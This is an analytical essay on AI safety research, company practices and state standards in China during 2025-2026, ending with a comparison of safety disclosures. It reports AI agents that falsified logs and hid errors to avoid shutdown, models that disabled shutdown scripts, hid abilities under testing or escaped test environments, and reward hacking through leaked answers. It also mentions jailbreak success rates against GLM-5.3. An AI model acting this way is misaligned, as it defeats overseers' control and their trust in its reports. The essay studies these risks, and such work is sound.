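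The agreement is encouraging, but it is partly due to shared tools. The laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, and used ProtocolQA, the biology test that METR and OpenAI discussed before the release of gpt-oss.

The laboratory did not include its own InternLM models, although the Fudan team had tested three of them for self-replication a few months earlier. This is a significant gap because those are the models whose release the laboratory could suspend. It can't make Anthropic or Alibaba add a safeguard, even if it puts a Claude or Qwen model in the yellow zone.

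The report also conflicts with Fudan's announcement that models had already crossed the red line on self-replication, because the laboratory found that none had. The two teams, which work in the same city, mostly disagree about where the line should be, so they give developers different answers about when to stop. Fudan's researchers drew the line at the ability to make a working copy, and the laboratory drew it at an outcome that society could not tolerate. The laboratory's definition is closer to what most people would mean by a reason to halt development, but it is harder to test.

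*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated report released in February, has harder cyber tests and examines agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways of reducing the risks, which makes the report more useful to developers. But the report covers only five areas and leaves out biological and chemical weapons, where the first report was least certain.

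Concordia AI has since taken the idea to Z.ai, a developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua. Three people from Z.ai contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### Alignment research in 2026

Some Chinese researchers have moved from testing what models can do to studying why they behave badly. In March 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a paper on models that outwardly comply while their internal representations remain unaligned. The host of The Cognitive Revolution called this a complete cultural victory for the Western forum LessWrong.

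In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile studied a related problem in agents. The team put ten leading models in situations where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China.

The team identified two main triggers. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when they seemed likely to be shut down. Others bent the rules out of loyalty to the person or group they were serving. Models with stronger reasoning deceived people less often, but they did not misbehave less overall, because they broke rules more openly and gave reasons for doing so.

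The 65 percent figure reflects how agents behave when they have no honest way to finish a task. It does not show much about how often they misbehave in ordinary work, where an honest way usually exists. A company that sells agents could train them to stop and report when they cannot finish.

### The Tsinghua safety hub

In July 2026, Tsinghua University opened the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub and marked the launch with an international research meeting at its College of AI. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao heads the college, which dates from April 2024. The university listed the event in its Chinese-language news on July 21, but the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who attended, found no coverage in English.

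Speakers at the launch of the Tsinghua hub said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which give safety researchers from different organizations a shared place to work. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. The Tsinghua hub plans to send students abroad and bring in residents from other countries, and its founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Slides at the launch cited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

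The hub could give Chinese researchers something like the network of contacts that Western nonprofits built over years, and some of its students will probably work for developers. It does not by itself give anyone access to a company's unreleased models.

### Getting a result to a developer

Fan and colleagues measured how QwQ-32B behaved when it recognized a test, but without inside access they could not trace the cause in Alibaba's training. University researchers can retrain their own copy of a Qwen model to refuse an order to replicate itself, but the copies Alibaba's customers use stay the same unless Alibaba retrains them.

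Academic careers give researchers little reason to press companies to use their work. A paper counts toward a professor's next promotion whether or not a developer uses it, while months spent helping a company's engineers adapt the method may produce nothing to publish. The evidence that this matters in China comes mostly from observers' impressions. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found Chinese safety researchers to be conventional academics advancing their careers, much like American professors, but admitted not knowing exactly how Chinese academic careers work. Logogram suspects that some experts, especially those who took up the subject recently, publish on safety largely to be seen as farsighted.

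Some safety research is easier for model developers to use. Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply its findings to its own model, InternLM, though InternLM has far fewer users than DeepSeek or Qwen. Companies can use open tools such as AgentDoG without having to turn a paper into software, and some university teams write papers with companies.

The researchers' distance from developers does let them test rival companies' models side by side and publish what they find. Pan and colleagues contradicted OpenAI and Google on self-replication without needing approval from either company's lawyers, whereas METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese experts still generally avoid public statements that conflict with Party guidelines, but criticism of a company's model seldom conflicts with them.

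The Fudan team also complained that OpenAI and Google had published too little about their self-replication tests for anyone to repeat them. The team released the program that connected its own models to the computer, so other researchers can run its test on any new open-weight model.

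## Safety work inside Chinese companies

Engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek can trace an unwanted behavior to the training that caused it and change the model that customers use, which the Fudan team could not do. Chinese developers seldom describe their safety staff, so it is hard to tell how much of this work their engineers do.

### Teams and staffing

Among Chinese companies, ByteDance has disclosed the most about its safety work. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model Alignment & Preparedness. According to Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), Yan Lin runs it and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, and its first members came from the Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team. Its remit extends well beyond content safety to include making AI agents safer and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Yicai Global's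 *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* cites a newspaper's claim that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had such a department.

ByteDance's Seed is recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, for an AI safety team. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to what the teams building its frontier models get. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it may matter more than the number of recruits. ByteDance also has a slightly older top-level department for AI data and safety, which TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) covered in August, but it deals mainly with training data.

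For the other companies, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) gives a rough estimate of 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction in each main Chinese company. CMLKevin and Sun teach safety courses that many company employees attend, so they are better placed to guess than most outsiders. But they also want to place their own staff inside these companies and are looking for donors, which gives them a reason to emphasize the shortage. They write that project leads prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and that companies see a slower development cycle as too expensive.

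Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu feature prominently in ETO's broad count, but many of their articles have little to do with their own chatbots. Ant Group, the financial technology company behind Alipay, worked with CAICT to test another developer's model, DeepSeek R1. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk.

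When the start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to describe their risks to investors in prospectuses. Concordia AI welcomed these filings in *AI Safety in China* as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety. A prospectus covers whatever might cost shareholders money, such as a penalty for harmful output, so it is better evidence of which risks a company recognizes than of what its engineers do about them.

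### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of its safety work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. To teach R1 to avoid harmful answers, the company labeled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. It trained a reward model on those labels and used that model's scores in R1's reinforcement learning.

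DeepSeek then tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own, and used jailbreak prompts to try to get past the model's refusals. It rated R1 without added safeguards as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did better with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which checks conversations for suspicious keywords and sends anything it flags to another DeepSeek model for review. The system runs on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without it and has to build their own safeguards.

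The questions covered discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics. They show whether R1 refuses, but not how much it could help a determined attacker who got past the refusals. OpenAI tried to measure that kind of help for gpt-oss.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, had no comparable safety section. Comments from *Nature*'s reviewers led DeepSeek to disclose more about safety than it had volunteered. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card for V3.2, which came out in December 2025. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them, and doubted that V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous.

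### Models that game their rewards

Reward hacking is when a model in reinforcement learning cheats to get a high score. DeepSeek's main defense in training R1 was to use rewards that are hard to fool, such as checking a mathematical answer against the correct one. Questions of taste or helpfulness have no such check, so DeepSeek used a reward model to score those. It used that model only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

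Agents have more opportunities to cheat. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair a bug and rewards it when the program passes a test. If the practice environment contains the project's Git log, a record of past changes, the agent can copy the human programmer's repair from it. The agent then learns to search for leaked answers instead of repairing software. CMLKevin and Sun report such leaks in two-thirds of the environments that the phone maker Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model. They also blame Chinese data vendors for supplying developers with unreliable environments.

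Z.ai checked the graders it used for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a separate AI agent first confirmed that a task was solvable and then scored the model's attempt. Z.ai counted the agent's verdict only if the agent had accepted a known correct solution and rejected both untouched and unfinished work. This catches graders that are too strict or too lenient in obvious ways, but a grader could still pass the check and later accept a cheat that looks like a finished solution.

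DeepSeek has also been working on reward hacking by agents, a subject that Concordia AI covered in October 2026. Companies have a commercial reason to do this work, because an agent that fakes its results is useless to customers. But CMLKevin and Sun think Chinese developers assign too few people to the work.

### Alibaba's safety classifiers

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, in September 2025. The models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, so even a small company can afford to run one. One version checks a complete prompt or response, while another checks a response as the main model generates it and can stop the response partway through.

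The classifiers sort text into "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The "controversial" label lets a children's app block material that a research tool would allow. Their categories include violence, self-harm, personal data and politically sensitive topics, so the same software can serve both a safety team and a Chinese censor. Anthropic's classifiers are much narrower and block help with weapons.

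The Qwen team also used the Qwen3Guard classifier to train a small Qwen model, rewarding the model for answers the classifier labeled safe. This makes the research more useful for open-weight models, because their users can leave out a separate filter. The team did not disclose in the release which safeguards Alibaba runs on its own chatbot.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights (trained parameters) of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly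 cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model completed 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which require a working attack, within six hours. Its predecessor completed 39. The card describes how Z.ai stopped the model from cheating on these tests but includes no safety results.

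Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid service during the delay, but Z.ai reserved the most sensitive features for vetted security partners. Its protections included screening requests for risk, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training is part of the model, so a person who runs the weights on another computer avoids the screening and monitoring, and can try to train the refusals away. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model.

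The refusals were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But in July the American government's testing center, CAISI, had similarly found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits.

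*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is mildly reassuring given the test results, though attackers rarely reveal which tools they used.

The two-week delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the safeguards. Z.ai had used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and a delay gives maintainers some time to fix them before attackers get the same tool.

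### Moonshot's filtered training data

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability it had reduced, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

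Moonshot removed material related to cybersecurity from the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81 percent and an unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Reuters. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it could still do most of the tasks and was better at them than its predecessor. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

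This safeguard has an advantage over Z.ai's screening because the gap in the model's knowledge remains after someone downloads the model. An attacker could fill the gap with further training, but that takes more data and skill than bypassing a model's refusals. Moonshot also measured the same model with and without the safeguard, which is the comparison outsiders need, but nobody outside the company has repeated it.

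Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. Under that aim, it could still publish a model as dangerous as any already available. The company may also have been responding to the Chinese government, which had proposed the week before to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

### Where the methods come from

Chinese companies can draw on their own research, on joint work with universities and on methods that Western researchers have published. A single product often uses more than one of these.

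Moonshot's filtering shows how hard it is to separate a company's own safety work from the influence of outside research. The company ran its own experiment, but the general idea was already public. In August 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations published *Deep Ignorance*, which showed that filtering biological material out of training data made open-weight models harder to adapt for dangerous uses. Moonshot may have read that paper, or it may have thought of the fairly obvious idea on its own.

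The path from a Chinese university to a product is clearer at Z.ai. In 2023 a group led by Minlie Huang at Tsinghua published *SafetyBench*, a benchmark of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The next year Z.ai, then called Zhipu, tested GLM-4 on it and reported the results in *ChatGLM*, a paper that its staff wrote with Tsinghua researchers. Huang is also an author of the technical report that the GLM-5.3 model card cites. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua and the two still share people, which probably made uptake easier than it would be for a professor without such ties.

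The research reached Z.ai as a multiple-choice safety test. This kind of test is rather limited, because a model can pick the safe answer from a list and still give a dangerous one when it writes freely. It is unclear whether the results led Z.ai to change GLM-4.

Other joint work had different aims. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security specialists that included Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) calls this red-teaming, which usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But the results it reports are flaws the model found in other companies' software, which are evidence of the model's skill and provide little information about its safeguards. In 2023, Tencent researchers and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, showed that people could get dangerous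 answers from a chatbot by writing to it in cipher, but their main target was OpenAI's GPT-4.

Western methods are easier to trace, because Chinese developers often name them in technical reports. In its report on V3, DeepSeek credits constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 for making a model harmless by having an AI judge answers against written principles. DeepSeek had V3 judge its own answers, and the main benefit it reported was better performance on open-ended questions. DeepSeek had trained an earlier chat model with direct preference optimization, a method from a Stanford team, and Alibaba used the same method for Qwen2.5. Both methods build on the human feedback research that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017.

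Copying a published method is different from copying a model's output. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* says American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Lambert thought the timing made it unlikely that those answers had significantly influenced Kimi K3.

Because companies borrow methods from foreign research, it is risky to credit a country's safety practice to its own research. If a Qwen model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that may be partly due to work at Stanford or OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese universities are good at getting findings into companies. A shortage of staff or an early launch date would explain poor refusals better than a lack of Chinese research, since Alibaba could read the Western papers for free.

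Methods also spread from China to the West. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that reduces computation by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question. American developers of open models have since used it. Like training on human feedback, it is a general method that developers can use to make a model safer or simply better at mathematics.

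### Large companies and start-ups

Large companies might do more for safety than start-ups, since they have more money, more to lose from a scandal, and security teams that predate chatbots. ByteDance's promise of computing power supports this view, because few start-ups could afford to match it. Alibaba also had the staff to build classifiers that cover 119 languages and dialects. The publication counts of Alibaba and Tencent support the view too.

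The most specific precautions of 2026 nevertheless came from Z.ai and Moonshot. One delayed releasing its model's weights, and the other deliberately made its model worse at a skill some customers want. Z.ai staff also contributed to Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models, and the company has stated generous terms for outside testers. ByteDance's new department has announced plans, but it is too early to expect results.

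CAICT's ratings don't favor the large companies either. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models (nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek) and placed only four below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large companies. Z.ai and Moonshot published the weights of models with strong hacking skills, so they had a more urgent problem than a company that keeps its best model on its own servers. Their precautions are also easier to see, because outsiders can tell when a download is delayed but can't see a filter inside a chatbot. DeepSeek, another start-up, described its tests of R1 in detail but three months later left safety testing out of its account of V3.2. A company's size seems to predict how much it can spend better than how carefully it will release a particular model.

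## How the Chinese state carries research into company duties

Z.ai and Moonshot took their 2026 precautions voluntarily, and their competitors did not have to do the same. Chinese officials have a way to extend a precaution to other companies. A researcher's finding can reach an official expert body, whose members write it into a standard, a test or a pledge, and regulators can then hold companies to it. Britain and the United States have no close equivalent. Their institutes can show a developer the flaws in its safeguards, but the developer decides what to do about them.

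### Zhou Bowen's working group

The main expert body is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). On March 20, 2026, TC260 announced an AI safety working group, WG9, to draft national safety standards. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, is also the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency center, a police research institute and the state's information security testing center, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the first meeting, on March 31, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks.

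The group's 89 member organizations also include companies, among them the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Siemens and Amazon's cloud business, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry. More than 200 organizations sent people to the second meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

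Researchers and developers had already drafted TC260 documents together. Two state-backed laboratories worked with Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business on a TC260 guide to the safe use of AI, which the committee released for comment in January 2026. A professor who wants Alibaba to adopt a finding normally has to reach the right engineer first, but a researcher in a drafting group can raise it directly with Alibaba's representative, though the representative can also argue for a weaker requirement.

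### Research findings in the framework

TC260 sets out its view of AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised every September since. The framework lists countermeasures for each risk but has no legal force. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly thirty risks in the second edition. Contributors to that edition included universities, leading research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei.

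That edition discussed at some length the danger that a model could help terrorists acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommended keeping sensitive material from those fields out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory, explained the new emphasis on human control in a commentary on the CAC's website.

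The third edition came out on September 14, 2026. TC260 again brought in research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A special panel in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface also raises concern about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

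Some of this is close to Chinese research, such as the Fudan group's earlier measurements of how models change their behavior when they recognize a test. But TC260 credits the panel's examples only to industry reports and names no paper. The third example closely matches the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face two months earlier. So an accident at an American company probably reached the Chinese framework faster than most Chinese papers could have.

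### Which risks became binding

Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended. A risk in the framework becomes a duty only after drafters turn it into a standard and regulators either make that standard mandatory or use it when deciding whether a company may operate. Sheehan and Singer expect China to do this much faster than the United States, where the national standards institute has published similar voluntary guidance.

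The standard for labeling AI-generated content shows how fast the system can work. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for 24 current and future standards in January 2025. The mandatory labeling standard took effect on September 1, 2025, a year after the framework, although some of the drafting had probably begun before the framework came out. Four generative AI standards took effect that year, and only this one was mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide.

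The frameworks cover all five risks in this table, but only the first has a mandatory standard in force.

| Risk | Work on a standard | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| People mistake AI-generated content for real | Finished | Mandatory since September 2025 |
| Users become dependent on human-like chatbots | Approval expected in April 2027 | CAC regulation issued in April 2026, mandatory standard to follow |
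| Agents exceed their authority | Proposed in spring 2026 | Mandatory if adopted |
| Models escape human control | Guide to safety guardrails planned in January 2025 | Advice only |
| Models help people make weapons of mass destruction | No dedicated standard among the priorities for 2026 | Advice only |

The proposed agent standard is the closest officials have come to a duty on loss of control. According to SESEC, the CAC proposed it and the phone company China Mobile is leading the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, records of the agent's actions, and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that "agent" has no settled definition, that the technology is immature, and that early rules could hold back innovation.

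A more serious problem is that a shutdown requirement may test only whether an agent has an off switch that works on the day of the inspection. TC260's own framework describes models that disabled such a switch in the middle of a task, and detecting that takes the kind of experiment the Fudan group runs. The drafters could add such an experiment, but SESEC's summary of the standard does not mention one.

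Agents moved up the agenda largely because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and spread quickly in China in early 2026. Several agencies issued warnings about it, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely. Concordia AI notes that work on agent standards had already begun, but expects the episode to speed it up considerably. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities also worked with CAICT to disclose and patch one of OpenClaw's flaws.

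Labeling had two advantages over loss of control as the subject of a mandatory standard. It serves content control, which Sheehan and Singer call the core driver of China's binding AI rules. A label is also easy to check, and a mandatory standard needs a clear criterion for passing. Researchers have not yet given the drafters an agreed test for whether a model could escape control. Zhou's laboratory and the Fudan group disagreed about whether models had already crossed the red line for self-replication.

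Even the groundwork is progressing slowly. Ten days after publishing the second framework, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. More than six months later, in April 2026, the standard was still on the committee's list of drafting priorities.

### The review before launch

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first assess the service's safety and register it with the CAC. Ng explained in a 2024 talk that these self-assessments largely follow a technical document from TC260, so the registration requirement gives weight to a document that is formally voluntary. SESEC (2026) describes this as an established pattern in China, where voluntary standards become practical conditions for entering the market.

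Self-replication nearly entered the review this way. In February 2024, TC260's technical document listed it among long-term risks but gave no concrete test for it. Drafters left those risks out of the national standard's first draft in May. Frontier risks returned that September in the framework, which is voluntary for companies. The Fudan group did not publish a usable test for self-replication until December.

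Officials could put it back without a new law. Ng argued that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, for instance, they could ask developers to include that risk in the existing self-assessment.

China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public and exempt research and development that stays inside a company, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally before any review begins. Better tests would not close this gap. Models can cause harm at that stage, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. For open-weight models, reviewing the developer's online chatbot also does little to control what people do with the same model after they download it.

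Some legal scholars want to close the first gap. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a model law that would require developers to monitor and assess catastrophic risks throughout a model's life, but the government has not committed to passing a general AI law. For now, according to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, Chinese rules do not require frontier developers to regularly attack their own models to find flaws. The newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes Zhang as saying that the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

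### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT offers companies a test, the AI Safety Benchmark, rather than a rule. The first version, launched in 2024, measured harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The second, released on February 10, 2026, added frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Chinese laboratories had already been publishing on all of these subjects. CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of WG9, so a test that works at CAICT has a good chance of becoming part of a standard.

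The benchmark's published results cover much less than it was designed to test. In 2025 CAICT reported only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow.

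Companies volunteer for these tests and receive a certificate. CAICT keeps most of the results anonymous, which probably makes companies more willing to take part but removes much of the pressure on those that do badly. In July 2025 it rated two models as high risk, but the rating did not require any developer to make changes.

Loss of control may also remain a lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT itself. The report accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Meanwhile, a research center under the industry ministry, to which CAICT also belongs, began recruiting companies in July 2026 to build a separate benchmark because it considered existing ones inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators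 target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Robustness includes resistance to jailbreaks, which is part of frontier safety, but none of the six is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

### The pledges

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Z.ai, signed safety commitments on December 24, 2024. The commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow more outside oversight and support research on frontier safety, particularly for agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls this Chinese industry's strongest collective position on safety up to that point.

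CAICT then asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025. It also referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged companies to share how they assess risks. A Western policy idea thus reached Chinese developers through a government think tank. But the exercise was meant to collect good practices for others to copy, and companies that sent nothing faced no penalty.

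The alliance and its partners renewed the commitments in July 2025, this time without DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out this absence and the slightly greater emphasis on frontier risks. In February 2026, 13 companies signed new commitments on agents, shortly before official warnings about OpenClaw multiplied.

Three Chinese companies, including Z.ai, had also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 international summit in Seoul. These are more demanding than the Chinese pledges because each signatory has to publish a safety framework that defines when a model's risks become intolerable. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too.

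At Seoul, Z.ai promised a company framework. It has since moved closer to one by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights and through its staff's work on Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models, but neither fulfils that promise. A company framework would have set out beforehand how good at hacking a model must be to trigger a delay and what Z.ai must fix before the delay ends. Outsiders could then have judged whether GLM-5.3's two-week delay was long enough.

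### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA has neither the mandate nor the resources to check these promises. Singer and colleagues found that it imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. As of October 2025, it had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, although a government planning official had confirmed its state backing.

CnAISDA matters to this route mainly because two of its leading figures, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, also hold posts in WG9. They can hear about a foreign institute's results through CnAISDA and propose a standard in WG9. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. WG9's priorities for 2026 do not include such thresholds, though the planned standard for grading risks could eventually contain them.

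Its diplomatic role may shrink as well. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organization promoted by China would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's 2026 framework names that organization as a platform for international cooperation.

### One standard for every company

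Despite these weaknesses, the state route can reach every company at once. The fixes that the British institute prompted at OpenAI in 2025 protected OpenAI's customers, and other developers benefited only if they copied them. China's labeling standard took effect on the same day for every company it covers, including those with no safety researchers. If WG9 wrote a mandatory test for whether models refuse an order to replicate themselves, the Fudan group would not have to persuade Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot one by one.

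Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, said in the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the third framework as a benchmark when they supervise companies, although it is recommended rather than mandatory.

A standard may also matter more in China because of how developers there approach safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese frontier developers as generally treating safety as a compliance matter, with little independent research interest in it. GLM-5.3's delay and Moonshot's filtered training data are exceptions. If the description is broadly right, adding a risk to the official list would change developers' behavior more than another paper would, and leaving one off would do more harm because developers would be less likely to address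 it on their own.

Asia Society found that the authorities still focus on content and are unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control, while cooperation against criminals who misuse AI has better prospects. One sign of change among the leadership is that Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in connection with AI at the same conference, in July 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but cautions that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it. His use of the phrase still makes it somewhat easier politically for Zhou's group to turn the framework's advice into a requirement, if its members can agree on a test.

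## What developers in each place do

In both China and the West, companies that build frontier models still largely choose their own safety practices. Outsiders can judge those practices from the test results a company publishes, how its released models behave and, occasionally, an accident.

### Published test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure,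 but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

Counting every release probably makes the companies look worse than counting only their most important models would. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and reports tests for dangerous capabilities only on the largest, just one release in eight has a matching result, even though the company tested the version most likely to cause serious harm. This matters for Chinese developers because they publish so many open-weight models. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developers published such tests.

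SemiAnalysis's figures exclude tests that companies ran privately. They would also miss many of CAICT's assessments, because an anonymous result can't be matched to a model. Even with a generous allowance for these omissions, customers could have read very few results on launch day.

Nobody appears to have made the same count for Western companies. It would include the many small models that Google, Microsoft and Meta give away, some of which surely come with little safety information, so the Western figure would not be close to 100 percent either. A fairer comparison would count only each company's most capable model each year, but no one seems to have published such a count for either side.

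The two leading Western companies disclose much more than SemiAnalysis found developers in China disclosing. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released the models. The card has separate sections on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself, safeguards, and OpenAI's internal use of the models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers models that the company had not released. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents. Anthropic assigned the rating itself, but a company that only wanted good publicity would not have raised it.

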